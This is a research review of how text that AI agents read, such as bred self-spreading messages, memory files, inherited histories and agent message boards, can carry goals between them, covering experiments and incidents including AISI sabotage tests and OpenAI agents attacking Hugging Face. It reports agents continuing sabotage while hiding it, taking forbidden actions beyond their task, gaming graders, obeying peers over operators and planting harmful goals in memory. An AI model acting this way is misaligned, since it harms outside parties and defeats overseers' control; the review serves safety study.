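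All these messages contained an open request to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. The warning might not help against an essay without such a request.

### The "viral persona"

Many of the bred messages sounded alike, whatever they promoted. They often referred to resonance, echoes, mirrors and memory that survives erasure, and described agents as nodes in a network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a viral persona. Breeding may have favored the style because it helped messages spread, or the model that wrote the messages may tend to write this way.

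To test whether breeding produced the messages' style, the researchers had Kimi write new messages without it. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of these and in 99% of successful bred messages. Resonance appeared in 29% and 22%, respectively. The prompt explained some of this, since the share with consciousness or persistence fell to 53% when the prompt no longer stressed wiped contexts. Most of the style therefore came from Kimi and its instructions. Other models, except Llama 3.3 70B, wrote in much the same way when asked for self-spreading messages.

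The style seems to help some messages spread. When the researchers rewrote the messages without it, the harmful beliefs generally did worse, while most action messages did about as well as before. The researchers also found a direction in the activations of two open models that separated messages in this style from plain versions. Adding this direction made both models contact other agents more often. But the stylised messages may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, in which case the direction would partly reflect those appeals.

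The direction resembled those for characters such as an oracle. The directions for a student and, in one of the models, an assistant were among the least similar to it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that philosophical conversations about AI move models away from their default character. If text selects characters that a model already knows, these messages may bring out a kind of mystic who tends to recruit others.

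### A preference the messages never mention

Anyone reading the messages in those chains could see what they promoted. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference that the messages did not mention. They told a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to love a particular three-digit number, and measured how this changed its favourite animal. They tried all 1,000 numbers and, for each of ten animals, found ten numbers that made the model more likely to name that animal. For instance, loving 613 made it more likely to say "lion".

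The researchers then gave one of these numbers to the first of six agents and told it to spread its love for the number. Each agent wrote to the next. Afterwards, the researchers showed every agent its messages again and had it name its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded the fewer than 1% of conversations in which the animal's name came up.

Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, sometimes drastically, so they are the right comparison. On average, the first agent answered "lion" about 20 times as often with numbers linked to lions as with random numbers. The ratio fell to 5 in the third agent and 2 in the sixth. The effect was still statistically significant for six of the ten animals in the fourth agent, five in the fifth and three in the sixth. A similar test with truthfulness produced a much smaller effect. The model's accuracy on a quiz about common misconceptions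 differed by one point between numbers chosen to make it more truthful and numbers chosen to make it less truthful. Two agents later, the gap was 0.4 points.

The agents passed along only talk of the number 613. Each agent linked the number to lions independently, because of associations in its own weights. These associations differ between models, so the preference for lions should disappear when the message reaches a different model, even if that model keeps praising 613. A filter that looked for lions would find nothing in the messages, which is a problem for anyone monitoring agents. But the experiment measured what small models said while the messages were still in their context, and an agent gives up nothing by naming an animal.

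### From bred messages to ordinary reading

Both teams searched for texts that would work, so their successes show that ideas can travel between agents through messages and files, but not how often an ordinary text would start such a chain. An ordinary essay doesn't contain instructions to recruit others or to save it in a particular file. If an agent that has read the essay against eating meat brings it up in one meeting out of 10, and the other agent takes up the concern one time in 20, then p is 0.005. Each agent would need more than 200 meetings while it still had the concern for it to keep spreading.

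The failures are more informative about ordinary reading. If months of breeding could not produce a post that got past its first reader, an ordinary post would be unlikely to do better. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran shorter searches on their simulated network, but even those make this a reasonable guess. It is safe only for texts like the ones they tried. Kimi nearly always wrote open appeals to spread, so the search hardly tested quieter texts, whose ideas an agent might repeat simply because they seemed relevant. Deployed agents also read vastly more text than anyone has bred. That text could include, by accident, a message that spreads well, and selection could then improve it without anyone breeding it.

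Researchers could test the effect of ordinary reading directly by passing unaltered texts through the same chain. Some first agents would read the essay against eating meat, and others a manual on ship maintenance. Neither text would contain a request. After several handoffs, the researchers would delete any passages that agents had copied word for word and have the last agents buy mouse traps. If the last agents in the essay chains paid extra for humane traps more often than those in the manual chains, a concern for animals would have spread without anyone designing it to.

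## Experiments on what remains when the text is gone

A model with fixed weights returns to its old behaviour once its context and files are gone, so a change lasts only if something preserves it. That could be the rest of the same conversation, a compaction summary, a memory file, unfinished work that one agent takes over from another, or later training on model-written text. Researchers have tested all five, but they have fully removed the original text only in tests of summaries, memory files and training. In tests of the other two, the model could still read a record of what it or another agent had done.

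### The rest of the same conversation

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal while running a simulated hedge fund. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no stock served both goals. Emails and news reports then pressed it towards the other goal. An agent maximising profit might read, for example, that heavy metals had contaminated the groundwater near the company's facilities. The researchers measured drift as

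GD = 0.5 − 0.5·(S − M)/T

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the other one, and T is the total budget. A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and 10% in cash has a drift of 0.25. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure. Seven newer models stayed at or very near zero for all 30 steps, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately.

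In another test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. The GPT-5 and Gemini models switched goals at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it could reason first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently kept maximising profit, even though the instruction to do so was gone. However, their 15 steps of profit-seeking were still in the conversation, and the messages they received after the edit also argued for profit. These models may have missed the edit, or treated their earlier actions as better evidence of what the operator wanted. Vaid's result on carry-over has a similar limit, since his agents cheated more on a second problem only while the first was still in the conversation.

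Even within one conversation, drift may not keep growing. *Drift No More* (2025) measured how far models diverged from a reference that kept to the user's goal, and described the divergence as a process that can settle at a stable level. In a simple version, each turn keeps a fraction r of the existing divergence and adds a fixed amount c, so the divergence settles at c/(1 − r). With r = 0.8 and c = 0.1, it levels off at 0.5. Reminding the models of the user's goal lowered the level at which their divergence settled. Reminders would presumably help less if a model no longer favoured what the user wanted.

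### Compaction summaries

Compaction provides a natural removal test because the summary may omit the sentence a researcher is studying. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long run of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in view, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of cases.

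For five of the models, another model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary omitted it. Agents that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time. The last two figures cover slightly different sets of models and conditions, but they are close enough to suggest that having worked under a rule has little effect on an agent's behavior once the rule is gone.

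Compaction weakened values from training much less. It raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6. Models often refuse requests to violate these norms even without being given a rule, so losing the rule changed little.

The model that wrote the summary had more influence than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Shorter summaries were also riskier. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

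A model's tone is more likely than a specific rule to survive compaction. In *ContextEcho*, 169 compactions across 57 real coding sessions changed the average score for how assistant-like the model sounded by only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The tone may survive because it doesn't depend on any particular sentence. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions shifted it about as much as the session's own text did. Almost any summary of coding work still reads like coding work, even if it omits the sentence that contains a rule.

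This finding depends on an uncertain measurement. Judge models from five families disagreed on whether the average session made a model sound more or less like an assistant, though they broadly agreed on which models drifted more. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual tone in nearly all the models tested. But the reminder included an explicit statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which largely determined its answers to questions about its favourite programming language, so the recovery is weak evidence about how deep the drift had gone.

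### Memory files

A goal can last much longer if an agent writes it in a memory file. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave an agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not achieve in its current session, then tested whether a later agent would achieve it. In one of their 20 scenarios, the first agent's system prompt led it to treat a folder of documentation as a security risk. It had no permission to delete files, so it wrote the goal into its memory. The next agent had an ordinary system prompt and the unrelated job of saving code changes. It loaded the note, found the folder and deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

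When the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, the later agent carried it out in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only the agent's beliefs, wants and habits, without explicitly telling it to pursue the goal or save it. That rate ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 5 at 13%. When the first agent had an ordinary prompt, the later agent never took the harmful action.

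These rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers ran an automated search for a prompt that worked in each combination of model and scenario. Some of the weaker prompts also hinted at the method, and one described the agent as keeping working notes because it expected to meet similar environments again.

The first agent's prompt was gone by the second session, so the goal survived the removal of the text that created it. However, the notes often spelled out the harmful action or presented it as ordinary policy, and the later agent may just have followed them. The timing of its attempts supports this explanation, because an agent that wanted the outcome would have had good reason to wait for an opportunity. Later agents attempted the action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs when the action was blocked, monitored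 or irrelevant.

Das and colleagues also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of ten combinations of model and scenario, these sessions added a good deal to the memory file, and in five of those eight the later agent still took the action about as often as at the start. The effect faded in the three combinations with the most harmful goals. In one, the goal was for Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy its own weights to an outside server, and the action stopped after an agent in the eleventh session added a warning that the note was malicious. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged the note as inconsistent with what it could see. Later agents could therefore still reject the goal because of their own values, but only if one of them recognised the harm.

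When the researchers removed the memory tool but let ordinary files persist, the first agents still wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions. Later agents acted on it in only 11% of runs, mainly because they rarely found and opened the file. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas also spread much better from files that agents loaded automatically.

A stored preference can affect decisions that have nothing to do with it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put traits such as thrift, impatience or a taste for risk into agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks where these traits should not have mattered. All eight models chose worse tool settings more often with these memories (38 to 83% of cases, depending on the model) than with neutral ones (5 to 12%). This is stronger evidence on the action and reach tests than most experiments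 provide, although the researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios to bring out the effect. But the memories were meant to help agents suit their users, and an agent that knows its user is thrifty may wrongly guess that she always wants the cheapest option. That would be a false belief about the user rather than a new value of the agent's own.

Agents can also rewrite the file that describes their own values. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, with characters ranging from helpful to ruthless, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values and moral limits, plus a copy that it could edit when it reflected on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits. The largest group had 27 limits about self-deception, including "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

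An edit like this resembles the case where an agent writes a concern for animals into its character file. But Ng and colleagues point out that an edited profile doesn't show that the agent has acquired a lasting value or changed how it acts. The reflection prompt may also have invited edits, because it showed each agent both versions of its profile and asked whether it had changed. Many agents died before they had gathered enough memories to reflect. Since the simulation doesn't force agents to respect their stated limits, researchers could compare the edits with what each agent did afterwards.

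None of these experiments began with an agent reading an ordinary document. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes how an agent could read a feed of social media posts, select some and save them in its memory. An essay on farm animals could enter the memory this way as a fact, an instruction or a concern. Das and colleagues' results suggest that an instruction would often be effective, but they don't show how often an agent would turn an essay into one.

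### Another agent's unfinished work

Agents often take over tasks from other agents, along with the full history. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the hedge fund until it had drifted, then had newer models take over for ten more steps. In one version, GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure from emails. In two others, the system prompt had told it to minimise emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. The newer models took over ten steps after GPT-4o-mini should have changed goals.

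| Model | Took over after drift under pressure | Consistently returned to zero drift after a 16-step first phase | Consistently returned to zero drift after a 32-step first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | No | No |
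| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Inconsistent | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Generally drifted further | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Generally drifted further | No | No |

All seven had resisted the emails when they ran the fund from the start, so a model that passes a test with a clean history may still fail with an inherited one. Some of the drift was probably inertia, because after the 32-step phase most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required agents to use the whole budget. When the researchers left out that explicit requirement, GPT-5-mini struggled in the pressure version too. Inertia can't explain why Qwen3 and standard Gemini took new actions that increased the drift.

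How reliably a model followed its system prompt didn't predict whether it would drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, even though it had drifted elsewhere, while the Gemini models usually followed the user.

Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, but they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini in the pressure version, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift. If inherited histories mainly gave models an excuse to follow their own values, there should have been more drift here than at the hedge fund, because most people would rather treat the sickest first. The researchers think sorting a queue was an easier task to get right.

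In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied a more serious kind of inheritance. In its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, models acted as research agents inside an AI company. Some of the 297 scenarios in the full test set include a threat to replace the model being tested, which could give that model its own motive for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also describes such threats in earlier tests.

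In the ordinary version, the model started the research task from the beginning. AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models, and manual review showed that the few apparent cases were errors by the grading model. In the continuation version, a separate model wrote a realistic history in which an agent had begun to sabotage the research. The researchers cut the history off at various points and had the tested model continue from there. The tested model could report and correct the sabotage or actively continue it.

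| Model | Sabotage it began unprompted | Inherited sabotage it actively continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more deceptive when it continued. When the history included reasoning about sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of the cases it continued, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why the models differed.

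The contrast with the ordinary version suggests that the inherited history, not just the research task, led models to sabotage. But the history was in the context throughout, so the test measures how models respond to sabotage they can see. To test whether the effect persists, researchers would have to move the model to a clean project afterwards. Researchers working with AISI are building a broader test covering summaries, memory files, shared code, messages and web pages, but they appear not to have published it by early December 2026.

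### Histories that the model did not write

A model can continue a half-finished sabotage attempt without favouring sabotage. It could treat the history as evidence of what comes next, and so predict more sabotage. It could also assume, as a new employee might, that there was a good reason for the earlier decision.

The opposite problem arises if a model notices that it did not write the history attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial choices on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text in the model's name that favoured the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing unaltered text.

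Models often rejected planted reasoning without recognising that it wasn't theirs. When the researchers inserted reasoning for the other option, Opus 4.5 returned to its original preference in 49% of cases, and in about half of those it still said the reasoning was its own. An unfamiliar writing style mostly affected whether models disowned the text, while disagreement with their own preferences mostly affected whether they returned to their original answer. Returning to the original answer matters more for persistence, because it shows that a preference planted in the model's earlier output often fails to replace the one it started with.

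When the inserted history described seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned it in 88% of cases. The researchers had no real examples of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so they could not check whether it would also disown its own misconduct, though it might well. On records of coding work, Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful attempts, while the Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work, whoever had done it. Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags left by the testing software as a sign that messages were not its own.

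When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation containing a replaced message, the models rarely remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A model might still act on a suspicion it doesn't mention, so continuation tests could underestimate the risk from a genuine history. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, for example, but if that was because it recognised the histories as forged, it might behave differently with one it had really produced. AISI also found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which could affect the results with or without an inherited history.

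### Later training

Training on text changes a model's weights, so the effect can remain after the text is gone. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that text can pass on a preference even when it seems unrelated to that preference. They had a model that favoured owls write lists of numbers, filtered the lists, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect, which they call subliminal learning, generally required both models to start from the same or very similar weights. Putting the lists in a model's context without training on them did not produce it.

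Subliminal learning is therefore not an effect of reading, unlike the shift towards lions in Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment. It could still matter for deployed models if companies train new versions on the output of old ones. A trait that one version picked up temporarily might then enter the weights of the next, even if nobody could find it in the training text.

A 2026 experiment tested how much a newly learned fact affects a model's behaviour. The researcher wrote 6,903 documents about an invented finding, in which a research consortium concludes in 2027 that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons, and trained the open model Qwen3-32B on these documents. The trained model accepted the finding on most measures of belief. The researcher then asked it 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen money from its user because it resented unpaid, degrading work. The trained model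 sided with the AI system in 38% of its answers, whereas the original model almost never did. Putting a summary of the finding in the original model's context had a stronger effect than the training.

The trained model's behaviour changed much less in longer conversations where another model played the user and set up a moral conflict. In an interview about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person, although the invented finding did not cover it, and in one run it endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could make unauthorised payments to an AI system that complained of unpaid work, it behaved much like the original model. A sixth was inconclusive because the trained model kept inventing tool results. The researcher ran each scenario only four or five times per model, so could have missed a modest change. The researcher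 didn't run these longer tests with the summary in the context, so it's unclear whether the summary's stronger effect would have extended to them.

The documents taught the model a claim about which beings matter morally, so even its changed answers might come from applying old values to a new belief. The interviews came close to testing this. When the interviewer challenged the model about the consortium, it sometimes admitted that it might have made the consortium up. If its support for AI rights varied with its confidence in the consortium, the training had changed a belief. If the support remained after the model had given up the claim, that would be evidence of a new value in the weights.

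## Observations of deployed systems

In an experiment, a researcher can remove a text and see which behaviour remains. Nobody does this when a deployed system goes wrong, so an incident proves that something can happen but usually leaves several possible causes. Incidents are still useful because they involve text that nobody wrote for a study, and sometimes far more agents than a researcher could afford to run. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether reading can change what a model favours. In three of them, members of the public were using the systems. The other two happened during cybersecurity tests in which agents, with some safeguards switched off, acted on real companies and websites.

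### Grok and the posts it answered

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On the social network X, people can tag it in a conversation, and it reads the earlier posts before replying. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI explained four days later that an update, live for 16 hours, had given Grok some outdated instructions. These told it not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reply as a human would, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. In its account, they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

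Grok was therefore responding to two texts, the users' posts and its operator's instruction to match them. xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause and that it had removed the outdated code. If so, the shift was temporary, and much of it was compliance with the instruction. But xAI had an interest in blaming the instructions rather than the model, and it did not publish its experiments. Grok may also have been imitating a familiar character, since a handful of harmless facts about Hitler was enough to make Llama answer as him in Berczi and colleagues' experiment.

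The name "MechaHitler" persisted after the instructions were gone. A week after the incident, xAI reported that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. It found the widely shared "MechaHitler" posts and gave that name as its answer. The web had acted as an unplanned form of memory. Grok 4 picked up only a false belief about its name, but a temporary persona can evidently leave behind text that a later model treats as evidence of its own identity.

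### Personas that users carried between chatbots

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay, Adele Lopez described people whose chatbots, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical character that talked about spirals, awakening and its own survival. Some users posted texts, often called seeds, that were meant to bring out the same character in a new chat, sometimes on another company's model. Because users copied the texts, the character could move between unconnected systems.

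A character that returns because somebody pastes in its description has not passed the removal test. The seeds also contained more or less open requests for the character, so a chatbot that adopted it may have been doing what its user asked.

It is also unclear how much the chatbots influenced each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that Lopez's personas shared themes with their own "viral persona", and that such themes are also fairly common when a model talks to itself. Two chatbots could therefore sound alike because their training gave them similar tendencies. An arbitrary detail, such as an invented date in a seed, would be better evidence of copying. If chatbots later mentioned that date without the seed in their context, it must have reached them some other way.

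Lopez relied on what people chose to post publicly. Someone whose chatbot ignored a seed had little reason to write about it, and nobody knows how many people tried one. Her account is good evidence that people carried these texts from one system to another, but it can't show how often the texts worked or whether any model came to value what they promoted.

### The search of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity there and found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

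One reason may be that agents dilute an idea when they post about it. This happened in the researchers' simulated network, where no idea reached a second agent through posts alone. The researchers did get a moderate spread there among Gemini 3 Flash agents, using a message that persuaded them to run a program that overwrote their character files. Persuasion was needed only to get the agents to run the program.

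There was also little need for a chain on Moltbook, because any post could reach any agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that posting something many times might promote it better than relying on a chain.

The search could only find changes that appeared in posts. If an agent read an essay about farm animals on Moltbook and then booked different restaurants for its owner, the evidence would be in its files and bookings. People could also tell their agents what to post, so even a popular idea would not have shown that agents were persuading one another. The result is evidence that open appeals do not spread easily, but it provides little evidence about changes that would not appear in posts.

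### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specific flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a message board that other agents had improvised and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

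OpenAI let three outside researchers study about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Two of the researchers work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

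Most of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, because nobody could break into the software through the specified flaw. They soon found a shortcut to the answers. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they concluded from it that the grader would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

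Agents passed the mistake to one another in written notes. The agent that founded the board was running low on budget when a newcomer arrived with the same task and far more budget, so it wrote up its findings for the newcomer and warned that the grader was strict. The newcomer became one of the board's main organisers and built its plans on that warning. It also decided not to repeat a check that the notes listed as already done. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this organiser.

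Much of what followed can be explained without a new value. An agent that wanted to pass its test and wrongly believed the grader would reject its answer had a motive to join in. In that respect, the agents had picked up a false belief from the board, but their aim was the same as before.

### How newcomers reasoned

Agents that came across the board were often excited ("We've found other agents!") and tended to join work already under way without much thought about whether it would help them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

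Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or computing resources to share | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
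| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software it had been told to break into | 25 |
| To help its peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly every agent expected to gain something it had already wanted, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels, which were produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They also noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its labels could have made the motives look more reasonable than they were.

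Most agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The peers' example seems to have served as an excuse or a sign of what was normal, much as an accepted cheat did in Vaid's experiments. But this agent gave its impossible task as the first reason, and might have continued without the peers.

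OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident. In its clearest example, an agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions did not cover harming an outside company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent accepted this as authorisation and carried on.

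This agent already wanted to run the code, so the message removed a doubt rather than supplying a goal. The message also gave the agent a false belief about permission, since no agent on the board could authorise anything. Some agents are better examples of adopting a goal. According to OpenAI, they stopped considering what would help with their own task and began gathering access and information for the collective. One observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents did this.

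OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay on task when they meet "persuasive peers". In experiments by Ma and colleagues, small models trained to resist pressure also became worse at accepting corrections, so such training would need something to offset this effect.

### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. Organisers sent recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left.

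The recruiters mainly argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose. They believed that an agent that had already used the shortcut to see its answer was certain to fail, whereas the results of the experiment could "save hundreds". One such agent had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance. After others urged it on, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another had promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. When a recruiter held it to its promise, it decided that fairness and the benefit to others outweighed its reluctance. The researchers could not establish how the first agent's experiment turned out, or whether the second agent went through with its own.

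Agents that thought they were bound to fail would have seen little to lose in taking a loss for the group, so their sacrifices were a less demanding action test than they appear. These agents were wrong about their chances, because the grader did not consider how they had got their answers. The same false belief had drawn agents into the attack. An agent with a good chance of success was less generous. It had invented one of these risky experiments and suggested it to the others, but a few minutes before submitting its own work, it decided that the risk to its task was too high and withdrew.

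Other agents did help when they could gain nothing by it. One set up a test whose results would arrive only after its own run had ended, and called this altruistic. Agents also shared most discoveries freely, and the researchers saw none trying to use the others' work without contributing. This is reasonable evidence that many of them favoured helping their peers.

The agents probably did not learn to help other agents from the board. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and its technical report suggests that the habit spread from there to improvised channels. If so, the agents were already disposed to help other agents before they read the board, and they learned from it whom to help and with what.

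### Lines that agents would not cross

A few agents left when they saw what was happening. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's computers, called it "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

More often, agents took part in the attack but refused to do certain things. One found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent, which had probably taken part in the attack too, vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

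The obvious step for an agent with serious objections would have been to tell a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so and none that did. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone or treated the board as the proper authority.

The vetoes are hard to reconcile with a complete change of character, like the one that made Llama answer as Hitler. These agents kept some of their scruples from training and set others aside, which is closer to how people behave in a workplace with bad habits.

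### What the agents copied and what they reinvented

The clearest record of copying concerns a harmless habit, the use of personal mailboxes. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. A third mailbox appeared around eight hours after that, and within minutes another agent inspected it, noted the advantage of a shorter list and made its own. By the end of 13 July, the researchers had counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes, but this total does not distinguish copying from independent invention, as in the case of the first two agents.

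More than one agent came up with the idea of the board. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but in early July OpenAI rebuilt the software that held the messages, which also erased everything they had written. This was an unplanned test of whether agents would create a board without earlier messages to read. New agents started work on 7 July and had a board running the next day. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a smaller one five hours earlier.

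The old messages were gone, so the practice must have persisted in the model's weights or arisen again from the situation. The research model had been in training while the earlier boards were active, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in some cases. Messages containing information that agents were not supposed to share became much more common as training went on. Training may therefore have preserved the practice, although rewards for solving tasks probably mattered more than anything the agents had read. A capable model with an impossible task and a shared place to write might also come up with the practice on its own.

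Individual agents sometimes lost their recent memory when their computers reset, and they seem to have started keeping copies of their notes on the board for this reason. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents passed their work on to two later generations. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later set of agents that rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages. None of this shows whether an agent would have stayed loyal to the group in a new job where it couldn't see the board, because nobody tested this.

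The incident also does not show how customers' agents would behave. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, models' tendency to break into computers outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK AI Security Institute had an incident in late July while running models on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

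In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. This is a plain case of deployment-time spread, since information passed between separate runs through text on a public website. But all the agents had the same task from the start, so a later agent could use an earlier one's account without adopting a new aim.

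The shared material also makes the figures harder to interpret. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents. A rate of nine runs in 43 is less informative if some runs built on others than if all were independent.

AISI offers other explanations. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure when the agents realised that their actions were real. An agent that believed it was in a simulation may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

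### Who finds the message board

The agents that read the board in the OpenAI case were not a random sample, so the case does not show that the board corrupted them. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that had used more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

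Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents there were somewhat misaligned before they read it. He thinks similar reasoning applies to the AISI incident.

Comparing agents that read a message board with agents that don't can be very misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 10,000 agents are looking for a way to cheat, and that 60% of them find the board, but only 1% of the 9,000 honest agents do. The board then has 600 cheats and 90 honest agents. Even if reading it changes none of them, 87% of the agents on the board are cheats, compared with 4% of the rest. An investigator who relied on this comparison would think that the board had increased cheating twentyfold.

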